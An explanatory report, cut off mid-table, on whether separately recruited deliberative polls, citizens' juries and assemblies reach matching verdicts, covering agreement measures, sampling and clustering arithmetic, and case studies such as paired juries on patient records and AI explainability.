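# Do independent deliberative panels reach the same verdict on the same question?

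## What is a deliberated verdict, and why ask whether it repeats?

Deliberative polls, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are ways to find out what ordinary people think about a public question once they have studied it. Organisers recruit a cross-section of a population, usually with some random selection. They give participants evidence, access to experts and time for discussion, then record their final views. Political scientists call these bodies "mini-publics". In this report, a panel is any such body, and its verdict is whatever it concludes, in whatever form.

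Ned Crosby in the United States and Peter Dienel in Germany developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, and the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have held more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. An organiser normally puts a question to one panel only once, and one verdict cannot show whether a second panel, recruited separately and given the same evidence, would have reached the same conclusion.

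### From invitation to verdict

A deliberative poll begins as an ordinary opinion survey. A polling firm asks a random sample of people for their views on a list of proposals, often on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). It then invites the respondents, or a random subset of them, to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Before the event, they receive a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance and accuracy, according to CIVICUS's *Deliberative Polling*.

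At the event, the organisers assign people at random to small groups. Each group has a trained moderator, who keeps the discussion civil, stops talkative members from dominating and makes sure the group hears the main arguments in the briefing. The group's only joint task is to agree on questions, which its members then put to competing experts and politicians in a plenary session. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, confidentially. The political scientists O'Flynn and Sood stress in *What Would Dahl Say?* that nobody asks participants in a deliberative poll to reach a decision, let alone a consensus.

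The format also works online. *America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, a 2021 American poll, put 962 people into 104 small groups on a video platform. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes how software moderated the discussions, limiting each speaker to 45 seconds and prompting those who stayed silent. A second sample of 661 people served as a control group, answering essentially the same questionnaire over the same period without deliberating. The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions.

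A citizens' jury is smaller and works towards a joint answer. It usually has 12 to 25 members, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. In Australia, organisers typically post invitations to a sample of addresses, then select jurors from those who accept to match the area's census profile. Jurors receive an information pack and then hear witnesses, who include neutral experts and stakeholders arguing a case. In some recent juries, the jurors have chosen some of the witnesses. Crosby's original design takes five days, but many juries are shorter, and a few last less than a day. After the hearings, the jurors deliberate, settle their answer by consensus or by a vote (many juries require a supermajority of 70% or more), and write a report.

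A citizens' assembly takes a larger group, often about 100 people, through a similar sequence over weeks or months. Organisers commonly recruit in two stages, first inviting a random sample of the population and then holding a lottery among those who opt in (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). The best-known early example is British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform. The province asked its members to review the voting system and, if they saw fit, recommend another, which would go to a referendum. They voted by secret ballot. They could not change the size of the legislature, which stayed at 79 seats, and O'Flynn and Sood note that this excluded systems that need more seats to work well. A fair repeat of the assembly would have to keep that restriction, because it limited which systems members could recommend.

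Organisers use these names loosely. South Australia's "citizens' jury" on nuclear fuel storage had 350 people, several times as many as a typical assembly. A panel's design therefore matters more than its name when comparing it with another.

### Distributions, votes and written recommendations

The verdict of a deliberative poll is a distribution of opinion, not a vote to carry or defeat a motion. When South Koreans deliberated on unification in August 2011, the share who agreed that their country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The share who favoured continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. The result on aid can be described by the final level of support (78%) or by the shift during deliberation (35 points), and two panels might match on one measure but differ on the other.

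A vote reduces that information to an outcome. Suppose a jury needs 70% support to pass a recommendation, and 72% of its members are in favour. A second jury on the same question reaches 68%. Opinion in the two juries is almost identical, but only the first passes the recommendation. Panels with very different levels of support can also reach the same verdict, since 51% and 95% are both simple majorities in favour.

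Written recommendations are even harder to compare. The South Australian nuclear jury produced a majority report, in which two thirds of the jurors opposed the storage facility outright, and a minority report from the remaining third, who wanted the discussion to continue. If another jury had written "not until the state has a costed plan", someone would have had to judge whether that agreed with the majority report, the minority report or neither.

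Some deliberative exercises produce both a recommendation and a measured level of support. In 2017 a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and the panel recommended resuming. Among those who took a side, the share favouring resumption was 57.0% before the information stage, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*). If a repeat produced another majority for resumption but a final share well away from 59%, it would match the first result on the majority position but fail the stricter test of matching the level of support.

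### What the public would think

Fishkin argues that most people have little reason to study public policy, since one person's opinion rarely changes anything, and so conventional polls collect surface impressions. A deliberative poll is meant to show what Fishkin calls the "considered judgment of the public," or what people would think if they had a good opportunity to examine the issue. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, deliberation with a good sample should, in theory, show what the entire population would think if it could deliberate under similarly good conditions.

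Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this argument fundamentally counterfactual. The whole public never deliberates, so nobody can check the panel's answer against the one the public would have reached. An election poll, by contrast, can be checked against the election result.

A second panel is the nearest available substitute. Let θ be the share of the public that would support a proposal after deliberating under specified good conditions. If Fishkin is right, the final share of support in panel A is an estimate of θ, and panel B, drawn from the same public and given the same conditions, yields another. The two estimates should therefore differ only by chance, within a range we can calculate. If the difference is much larger, one sample may have been poor, or the conditions may have differed in a way that mattered. A more awkward possibility is that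 no single θ exists, because what the public "would think" depends on details that the phrase "good conditions" leaves open.

O'Flynn and Sood give a reason to take that last possibility seriously. People in a deliberative poll influence one another, so a person's final answer depends partly on who else was in the small group. If so, they argue, the same people shuffled into different groups would produce different results. Each participant has as many potential final opinions as there are groups they might have joined, and the event shows only one of them. O'Flynn and Sood suggest either making the groups as alike as possible, or modeling the influence of group composition and simulating every possible assignment to get a range of results instead of a single figure.

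As we read the argument, this weakens Fishkin's claim but does not refute it. θ becomes an average over people and over the groups they could have sat in. A panel estimates that average with more error than you would expect from its headcount, and how much more has to be measured.

Low attendance is another problem. Across 14 deliberative polls, O'Flynn and Sood found that roughly three quarters of those invited stayed away. About 92% of invitees took part in a local poll in China, compared with 12% in Greece and 4.1% in Argentina. Attendees typically know more about politics than those who stay away. Two panels recruited in the same way would share this bias, so they could agree closely while both misrepresenting the public. Fishkin's claim requires agreement between panels, but that agreement is not enough to prove it.

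The implication is weaker for juries and assemblies. Their advocates also call them a microcosm of the public, but a jury of 15 is a very rough one. Advocates also argue that the wider public will more readily accept a jury's decision because it comes from people like themselves. Someone who defends a jury purely as a fair procedure is not predicting what the next jury would decide. Whether panels should agree at all is a separate dispute.

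### Repeating a panel, a verdict or a finding

Researchers use "replication" and "reliability" for several different things, and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

One question is whether the same panel would reach the same verdict again. Researchers can answer it by surveying the same people later, as they did with both the deliberators and the control group about a year after the 2021 climate poll. This kind of follow-up shows whether opinions last, but not whether different people would have formed them. A panel might hold firmly for years to a view that it owed to one persuasive witness.

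To assess Fishkin's claim, we need to know whether another panel would agree. Finding out requires parallel panels, which organisers recruit separately and give the same question, evidence and procedure.

A researcher may also ask whether a finding about the process holds when the process is repeated. Morrell, Johnson and Black (2022), in *Mini-Public Replication*, asked this about the Citizens' Initiative Review, an American process based on the citizens' jury. In each review, about 20 citizens spend four days examining a measure that voters will soon decide. They spend one day on orientation, question advocates and experts the next, and then draft and revise a statement for voters. The statement gives the key facts and the best reasons to vote for and against the measure.

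Morrell and colleagues analysed three reviews from 2016 and repeated the analysis on three from 2018. At the end of each day, panellists circled which of six emotions they had felt. Much of the pattern was the same in both years. Enthusiasm was the most common emotion (71.4% of reports on average in 2016, 61.7% in 2018), happiness rose slowly over the four days, and happiness on the final day was again associated with higher ratings of the deliberation. But anger fell from 16.9% to 6.3%, and sympathy replaced it as the most common of the mid-level emotions.

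The study by Morrell and colleagues could not show whether a mini-public would reach the same verdict twice, because each panel considered a different proposal, though the title might suggest that one had done so. The 2016 panels considered marijuana legalisation in Arizona and in Massachusetts, and a corporate income tax in Oregon. The 2018 panels considered affordable housing in Portland, patient safety in Massachusetts and rent control in California. The two marijuana reviews come closest to a repeated question, but they dealt with proposals in different states, and the study compared the panellists' feelings, not the statements they wrote. The result is useful evidence that the procedure produces a similar experience each time, but panels with similar experiences could still reach opposite conclusions.

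### Who relies on a single verdict

Governments give these verdicts authority to varying degrees. The South Australian government usually commits to presenting jury recommendations directly to parliament, and some authorities agree in advance to carry them out. British Columbia put its assembly's recommendation to a referendum. If a second panel would have reached a different verdict, part of that authority rests on who happened to be on the panel.

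Researchers have recently begun to use panels to judge language models. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted a standard for telling beneficial influence on users' opinions from harmful influence. They used the opinion shifts on 65 proposals in four American deliberative polls as that standard. They then had 4,088 people discuss either those proposals or an unrelated topic with one of six models. On the whole, the conversations about the proposals moved opinion in the same direction as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the original poll results weakens the measured association, and that polls go out of date.

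Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, go further and describe deliberative polling as a source of "ground-truth belief revision". Their human data come from one event, the 2019 *America in One Room* poll of 526 registered voters. On five items about the opposing party, participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a 0 to 10 scale. Personas played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading balanced information, which Wali and Tayyab count as a reversal. Revel and Pénigaud report a still more ambitious proposal for developers to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the outcomes.

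In each case researchers use the panel's answer as the reference standard for scoring the model. If other participants would have reached a different answer, that limits how well any model can score. For the Shin-Kori poll, Jang and colleagues built simulated participants from the records of real respondents and ran them through a version of the deliberation on six language models. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, and the closest finished at 49.1% for resumption, against the real panel's 59.2%. How serious that error is depends partly on what share of a second Korean panel would have supported resumption.

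## When do two panels count as agreeing, and how often would chance make them differ?

Two panels will almost never end with identical figures, so comparing them requires a rule for what counts as a match and an estimate of how much they would differ by chance alone. Scientists who repeat one another's experiments have the same problem, and they have not settled on one rule. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 large replication projects and the literature on method, and found 50 measures of reproducibility. Only eight of the projects relied on a single measure. The review concludes that each measure addresses a distinct question, and the same is true of measures of agreement between panels.

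### Six tests, applied to one pair of panels

In an invented example, a city separately recruits two citizens' assemblies, A and B, with 100 members each, and puts the same four proposals for cutting traffic to both. The table shows the percentage of members who support each proposal before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bus lanes | 62 | 70 | 63 | 72 |
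| Lower speed limit | 60 | 54 | 70 | 83 |
| Congestion charge | 40 | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Higher parking fees | 41 | 35 | 38 | 31 |

Under majority agreement, two panels agree if both end on the same side of 50%. The assemblies agree on three proposals but split on the congestion charge, with 52% support in one and 48% in the other. The test suits an authority that will act on a majority, but when opinion is close, a small shift in support can change the result. Heyard and colleagues report the same weakness in replication projects that check only whether two effects have the same sign, because a trivial difference in how researchers carry out the replication can flip the sign of a small effect.

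If the city can afford only one measure, the natural test is whether both assemblies rank the same option first. They do not, because A prefers bus lanes and B prefers the speed limit. Sometimes a panel has no top option. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues asked juries of 18 in Manchester and Coventry which of three AI systems should screen job applicants. In Coventry 14 jurors chose the same system, while the Manchester jurors divided equally among the three.

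With a long list of proposals, it makes sense to compare the order in which the panels rank them. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, does this by taking the proposals two at a time. A pair is concordant if both panels prefer the same one of the two, and discordant if they prefer different ones:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Four proposals make six pairs. Panels A and B order five of them the same way and reverse only bus lanes and the speed limit, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used the same statistic to see whether deliberation changes the order of participants from most opposed to most supportive. They point out that τ does not change if everyone moves by the same amount. Likewise, B could support every proposal 20 points less than A, reversing several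 majorities, and τ would still be 1.

A raw τ also needs a baseline, because noise reorders people's answers a good deal even when nobody deliberates. Goyal and colleagues analysed the 2022 Meta Community Forum, an online deliberative poll that Stanford researchers ran with Meta in 32 countries. In its control group, the median τ between people's first and second answers was only 0.30.

The distance between levels is the gap in final support, which is 2, 29, 4 and 4 points for the four traffic proposals. Where participants answer on a scale from 0 to 10, researchers can compare averages, but two panels with the same average may have very different distributions of answers. If everyone in one panel answers 5 and the other panel divides evenly between 0 and 10, both average 5. The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by measuring how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn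 one distribution into the other, which is 5 points in this case. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a panel with its population.

A researcher interested in the effect of deliberation may care more about the direction of the shift. In both assemblies, support rose for bus lanes and the congestion charge and fell for parking fees. Support for the speed limit fell by 6 points in A and rose by 13 in B.

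Comparing written recommendations requires a measure of overlap, such as the number of shared recommendations divided by the number of distinct ones. Suppose panel A writes ten, panel B writes eight, and a reader finds six that match. Six of the 12 distinct recommendations are then shared, or 50%. A stricter reader who accepts only four matches would get 4 out of 14, or 29%. Readers differ even on much simpler judgements, as when Goyal and colleagues had four graduate students label 40 statements from discussions as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. One replication project in the review by Heyard and colleagues used an intermediate category for results that did not fully reproduce but led to the same conclusion. A similar category would help with two reports that make the same recommendation but attach different conditions.

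These tests give opposite results for the speed limit and the congestion charge. On the speed limit, the assemblies had the same majority, but their levels of support were 29 points apart and opinion moved in opposite directions. On the congestion charge, they had opposing majorities, but their levels of support were 4 points apart and support rose by 12 points in both.

Real juries have produced the congestion-charge pattern. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, ran two juries of 17 in Greater Manchester with the same witnesses. One question was whether a private company, paid by a hospital trust to compare deaths after surgery, should have access to patient records. Each jury gained five supporters, but support rose from 5 to 10 in one, giving a majority in favour, and from 1 to 6 in the other, leaving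 a majority against.

### What chance alone would do

Let p be the share of the public that would support a given proposal after deliberating (the θ of Fishkin's argument). Draw n people at random and code each answer as 1 for support and 0 for opposition. A single answer has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a panel's share and the true one:

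SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.55, the standard error is 12 percentage points for a jury of 17 and 2.5 points for a poll of 400. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Brustle and colleagues prove a similar rule for whole distributions of opinion, where the panel size that guarantees a Wasserstein distance below ε grows with 1/ε². Their guarantee does not depend on the size of the population, so it is the same for a panel of 400 drawn from a city or from a country.

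Let q be the probability that a panel shows the true majority. A jury of 17 with p = 0.55 does so if at least nine members are in favour. The binomial probability of this is q = 0.66, so about a third of such juries would show the wrong majority. For a poll of 400, true support is two standard errors above 50%, and the normal approximation gives q = 0.98.

Two panels agree if both show the true majority, with probability q × q, or if both miss it, with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q):

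P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

The chance that the two juries agree is 0.44 + 0.11, or about 55%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Two polls of 400 people agree about 96% of the time. If the public is split exactly evenly, q is one half and the chance of agreement stays at 50% however many people the organisers recruit.

Small juries agree much more often when opinion is lopsided. With p = 0.75, q rises to 0.99 and two juries of 17 agree about 98% of the time. But agreement depends on how far support is from the threshold, which need not be 50%. Under a 70% rule, a jury of 17 needs 12 votes to pass a proposal. If true support is 75%, a jury reaches 12 votes 77% of the time, and two juries agree on whether the proposal passes only 64% of the time.

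A raw agreement rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. If ten proposals all have true support of 75%, two juries of 17 should agree on 9.8 of them on average. If five of the ten have true support of 55% instead, the expected number falls to 7.6, even though the juries are no less reliable.

Comparing levels of support also requires a baseline for chance. The difference between two independent panels' shares has twice the variance of either share, so 95% of the time it should be no more than 1.96 × √2 times the standard error of one panel's share. With p = 0.55, that limit is 33 points for juries of 17, 14 points for assemblies of 100 and 7 points for polls of 400. Chance could therefore easily explain the 4-point gap between the invented assemblies on the congestion charge, but the 29-point gap on the speed limit is twice as large as chance would normally produce.

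The same arithmetic applies to the two juries in Tully and colleagues. Across both, 16 of 34 jurors (47%) supported access for the private company. If true support were 47%, two juries of 17 would reach opposite majorities 48% of the time and differ by four or more supporters 23% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence that the juries differed in anything except who happened to sit on them.

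In practice the true level of support, p, is unknown, and using the first panel's result in its place overstates how often a second panel would agree. Suppose a poll of 400 finds 55% support. If true support were exactly 55%, a second poll of the same size would show a majority 98% of the time. Allowing for the first poll's own sampling error lowers this to 92%, assuming no other information about the true level.

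According to Heyard and colleagues, some replication projects check whether one study's estimate falls inside the other's 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error in only one of the two. For the poll that found 55%, that interval runs from 50% to 60%, and a second, equally precise poll would fall inside it only about 83% of the time. A 95% prediction interval, which allows for error in both polls, runs from 48% to 62%.

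Sampling error matters less when a panel can compromise. Brustle and colleagues model the choice of a site for one facility that everybody wants close to home, and assume that a random panel picks the site that minimises its members' total distance to it. The chance of a badly placed site falls exponentially as the panel grows. A site counts as badly placed if its distance from the ideal site exceeds a threshold slightly over twice the average person's distance to the ideal site. Two such panels would probably choose sites within about four times that average distance of each other. This guarantee is loose, but there is none for a yes-or-no vote on an evenly split question.

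### When panel members influence one another

The standard error above treats the 400 answers as independent, but they no longer are once people have talked in small groups. In an American student poll from 2021 with 116 discussion rooms, Goyal and colleagues found that rooms where people voiced more support for a proposal shifted further towards it. They could not establish that the discussion caused the shift, because briefing materials might have changed people's minds before they spoke. Even so, opinions that move together within a room provide less information than the same number of independent opinions.

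The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much. It is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between groups. Suppose a group has m members and each answer has variance σ². The variance of the group's total is then mσ² plus m(m − 1) × ICC × σ², since every member's answer covaries with those of the other m − 1. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ICC]

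The term in square brackets is the design effect, a name the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide the same precision.

At an ICC of 0, the members of a group are no more alike than strangers and the design effect is 1. If everyone in a group ends with the same opinion, the ICC is 1, and 400 people in groups of ten count as 40. With an assumed ICC of 0.05 (measured values come later), the design effect for groups of ten is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 400 participants then count as 276, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.0 points, and q falls to 0.95. As a result, two polls of 400 agree 91% of the time, down from 96%.

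A citizens' jury that deliberates as a whole is a single group. With 17 members and the same ICC, the design effect is 1.8, so the jury is statistically equivalent to about nine independent people. At p = 0.75, two such juries would agree 93% of the time, compared with 98% if their members were independent.

| True support | Two panels of | Votes needed | Design effect | Chance that one panel reaches the threshold | Chance that two panels agree |
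|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 17 | more than half | 1 | 66% | 55% |
| 55% | 100 | more than half | 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 55% | 400 | more than half | 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 55% | 400 | more than half | 1.45 | 95% | 91% |
| 75% | 17 | more than half | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 75% | 17 | more than half | 1.8 | 96% | 93% |
| 75% | 17 | at least 70% | 1 | 77% | 64% |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes panels drawn at random from the whole public, but real panels are drawn from volunteers, who tend to be older and more highly educated, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). Tully and colleagues chose both of their juries from a single pool of 355 applicants and recruited most of the members through a jobs website, so p in their case is the level of support among people who answer that kind of advertisement.

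Quotas, which set how many places go to each group, make panels more alike. A random draw mirrors the population only on average, and *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) repeats an old objection that it can exclude a group completely. If a group makes up 10% of the public, a random jury of 17 has no member from it 17% of the time. Quotas prevent that, but they do little to reduce how much the vote varies between panels. Suppose half the public has a degree, and support is 70% among graduates and 40% among everyone else. Fixing the number of graduates on a jury of 17 reduces the standard error of the jury's support only from 12.1 to 11.5 points, because most of the disagreement is within each group.

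The type of lottery used to choose a panel also affects how often panels differ. For example, four people might volunteer for two seats, with Ann and Bob supporting a proposal and Cara and Dev opposing it. One organiser could toss a coin to seat either Ann and Bob or Cara and Dev. Another could draw two names from a hat. Both methods give everyone a 50% chance of a seat, but the coin toss always produces a unanimous panel, while the hat produces a divided one two times out of three. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of selection, and that details of the software often determine which one is used.

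Panellists often drop out on or around the first day, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), and data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) show that some groups drop out more than others. Reserves can help only if they have heard the evidence. Tully and colleagues lost one juror from each jury at the end of the first day and could not replace them because the reserves had gone home at lunchtime and missed the afternoon's witnesses.

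Evidence is another source of difference. Roberts et al. (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, warn that mini-publics can be highly open to manipulation if organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly. Even parallel panels can hear different testimony, because jurors ask their own questions and a witness may answer better on one day than another.

Finally, the two panels may come from populations that really do differ, or organisers may recruit them in ways that attract different people. Each panel then has its own true level of support and its own probability of showing a majority in favour, q_A and q_B, and the formula becomes:

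P(agree) = q_A × q_B + (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B)

Suppose support is 55% in one population and 48% in another. Two juries of 17, one from each population, would agree 48% of the time, compared with 55% if support were 55% in both. Detecting that difference would take many pairs of juries. Two polls of 400 would agree only 22% of the time, compared with 96% if support were equal at 55%. Larger panels agree more often when underlying opinion is the same and less often when it falls on opposite sides of the threshold. A high rate of disagreement between small juries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which situation applies.

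### Why one or two panels are not enough

A single panel can supply a standard error, and a deliberative poll can also supply an ICC, since analysts can compare its discussion groups with one another. Neither figure captures what the whole panel has in common. Write the panel's final share of support as

share = p + u + e

where e is the error from the choice of members and groups, and u is everything else peculiar to that panel: a persuasive witness, a facilitator's manner, the news that week. Suppose a witness in the plenary session raises support by eight points in all 40 groups of a poll. The groups will agree with one another, and the standard error will be reassuringly small. Nothing in the data distinguishes a public at 50% with a persuasive witness from a public at 58% without one. Between-panel variance includes the variance of u, and one panel provides only one value of it.

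Bringing the same people back does not solve this, partly because they remember what they decided. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) avoided the memory problem by changing the pseudonyms that online jurors saw, so that a jury did not realise it had deliberated together before. This design can measure how much a verdict depends on how the conversation happens to unfold, but not how much it depends on who is on the jury.

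Two parallel panels give a very poor estimate of how much results vary between panels. If their final polls are 58% and 52%, the estimated standard deviation between panels is the gap divided by √2, or 4.2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 135 points, and the upper end is impossible for a percentage. Two panels can also agree by chance, since even if the true standard deviation were 10 points, which would make any single verdict unreliable, about one pair in six would finish within three points of each other. With ten panels, the interval narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

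Asking the same two panels about many proposals helps, because the average squared gap over 40 proposals varies much less by chance than the squared gap on one. Researchers can compare that average with what they would expect from sampling and clustering, and treat any excess as a sign that something else is also making the panels differ. But the 40 gaps are not independent. If panel B happened to recruit a few more people who distrust government, it will probably lean the same way on every proposal to expand the state's powers, and the 40 comparisons will carry far less information than 40 separate pairs of panels.

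## Do panels in the same country, given the same evidence, agree?

The most direct test of whether a verdict repeats is to recruit two parallel panels in the same area, so that only the members differ. Tully and colleagues did this with their two juries on patient records, and theirs is the closest to a true replication among the published comparisons covered in this section. Other researchers have run one programme in several towns or cities, where location could also affect the verdicts.

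### Two juries on patient records

Each jury met for three days in Greater Manchester. The jurors had to imagine that an NHS body wanted to combine records from GPs and hospitals, with names removed, for research and for checking the quality of care. They decided whether to allow it, how much say patients should have, and which organisations should get access.

Both juries heard a GP explain what a patient record contains and an official from the data protection regulator explain the law. A health researcher then argued for wider use of records, a privacy campaigner argued for patient control, and an ethicist gave arguments on both sides. The organisers matched the juries on age, sex, ethnicity, education and attitude to data sharing. At recruitment, nine members of jury 1 and ten of jury 2 leaned towards sharing data.

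The juries agreed on the main question. In private polls while they were writing their reports, jury 1 voted 17 to 0 to let the NHS body create the records, and jury 2 voted 13 to 4. Both wanted to give patients a choice rather than only publish what the NHS planned to do, by 9 to 8 in jury 1 and 12 to 5 in jury 2. Both also preferred an opt-out system to an opt-in one, by 16 to 1 in jury 1 and 12 to 5 in jury 2.

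The majorities of the two juries agreed on all three votes, but the second vote was very close. If one more member of jury 1 had thought publication was enough, that jury would have recommended creating the records without giving patients any choice, and the two juries would have disagreed on a central condition.

Jury 2 looks more cautious on the first and third votes, but chance could explain both gaps. If the 34 jurors were split at random into two juries of 17 and voted the same way, all four opponents of the records would be in the same jury about 10% of the time. The six supporters of opting in would split 5 to 1 or 6 to 0 about 17% of the time.

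At the end of the third day, jurors individually filled in a final questionnaire that offered several versions of "yes". Thirteen members of jury 1 and ten of jury 2 chose the version with an opt-out. Nobody in either jury ticked "no", although four members of jury 2 had voted against the records a day earlier. They may have changed their minds or found it easier to say yes when it came with safeguards. Either way, the same 17 people gave noticeably different levels of support depending on when and how the organisers asked.

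Tully and colleagues report in their summary that 33 of the 34 jurors supported research use, with 24 favouring an opt-out, six an opt-in and three no consent process. Their counts for each jury add up to 23, four and four, plus three jurors who wrote in another answer. Most jurors favoured an opt-out on either count, but the difference between the counts is as large as some of the gaps between the juries.

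Support for an opt-out also moved in opposite directions, rising from 8 to 13 jurors in jury 1 and falling from 12 to 10 in jury 2.

The question about access allows a fuller comparison, because jurors considered seven possible users of the records both before and after deliberating. The table shows how many of the 17 jurors would have given access to each user.

| Who would get access | Jury 1 before | Jury 1 after | Jury 2 before | Jury 2 after |
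|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| NHS staff researching prescribing | 15 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| University staff researching prescribing | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Private company comparing deaths after surgery | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Drug company researching a genetic disease | 7 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
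| Insurance company setting premiums | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

After deliberation, the juries' majorities agreed on five of the seven. They differed on local authorities and on the private company, each of which had ten supporters in jury 1 and six in jury 2. Before deliberation they had differed on only one, so by this test the juries agreed slightly less after hearing the evidence.

The juries agreed more on how to order the seven users. Before deliberation, they ranked three of the 21 possible pairs in opposite ways. Afterwards they ranked none in opposite ways, though there were some ties. Both trusted NHS staff most, then universities (level with NHS staff in jury 1), then the drug company, with the insurer last.

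The direction of the shift also matched, in that total support did not fall for any user in either jury. As with the private company, both juries gained the same number of supporters for the drug company (five) and the insurer (one). But unchanged totals can hide changes of mind. In jury 2, support for university researchers stayed at 14, although three jurors withdrew their support and three others added theirs.

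Tully and colleagues describe jury 2 as more cautious and keener on patient control, but its caution applied to organisations outside the NHS. Jury 2 voted unanimously to give both groups of NHS staff access, while two members of jury 1 opposed access for each group.

The squared difference between the two juries, averaged over the seven questions, is 7.0. Dividing the same 34 jurors at random into two juries would give 5.3 on average. Because the excess is small and the seven answers are not independent, who happened to sit on each jury could explain all of these gaps. But a comparison of two juries of 17 would usually fail to detect a real difference of 20 points, so the result does not show that the juries were interchangeable.

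The two juries' reasons were more alike than their votes. In both, the reason for creating the records that received the most votes was that fuller data would produce more accurate evidence and so better care. Both juries wrote that an organisation seeking access should work mainly for public benefit, make a clear case for needing the records and have a good history of protecting data. Some of this similarity may come from the method. One facilitator drafted both reports on a screen, editing them as the jurors commented, and could easily have carried phrasing and structure from one jury to the next.

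### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

In February 2019 van der Veer and colleagues ran a second pair of juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 jurors who sat for five days. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, co-commissioned them. According to its report *Project explAIn* (2019), the two juries followed the same design and process and differed only in location and jurors.

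The jurors chose between three imaginary AI systems. System A was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, system B was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none. Jurors made the choice four times, for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. One expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations.

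| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

These votes combine the two juries, 36 jurors in all, but they show that the juries agreed on both health scenarios. System C received 31 votes for stroke diagnosis, so at least 13 of the 18 jurors in each city chose it. For the kidney scenario, the minimum is 15 of 18. Large majorities of both juries therefore preferred accuracy to explanation in health care.

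The juries differed over job applicants. Manchester's jury split evenly, with six votes for each system, while Coventry's gave 14 votes to system B, three to system C and one to system A. The Coventry figures for A and C come from subtracting Manchester's votes from the total.

This gap is harder to attribute to chance than any in the patient records pair. If the 36 jurors were split at random into two juries, the 20 supporters of system B would divide at least as unevenly as 14 and 6 only about 2% of the time. The chance of a gap that large in at least one of the four scenarios is higher, but still below 7%. So the juries may really have differed on this question, perhaps because of the local job market or an argument that caught on in one room, but with only one jury per city we can't distinguish between those explanations.

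Van der Veer and colleagues describe the two juries' voting on offenders as comparable. But only two votes separated systems A and B overall, so a difference of one or two jurors could have put A first in one city and B first in the other.

The organisers also framed the question the same way for both juries. They made jurors choose between accuracy and explanation, to see how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider this trade-off artificial. A third jury that could also choose an accurate system with a good explanation would probably have done so, and its verdict would have looked quite different. Agreement within a pair of juries therefore shows only that a verdict repeats when the question is framed the same way.

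### Three juries on wind farms

The sharpest disagreement was among three Scottish juries. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, compared juries in Aberfeldy (18 members), which had a large wind farm nearby, Helensburgh (14), where a developer had proposed one, and Coldstream (15), which had neither. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to answer the same question: what should be the key principles for deciding about wind farm development in Scotland, and why?

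The programme and facilitators were the same at every jury. Five witnesses appeared at each, but the organisers had to replace two of them in Coldstream. Jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each day, four times in all. Thompson and colleagues combined the answers into three scales, on which zero is neutral and a negative score means opposition to wind power. The table gives each jury's average scores on the first and last questionnaires.

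| Scale and range | Coldstream | Helensburgh | Aberfeldy |
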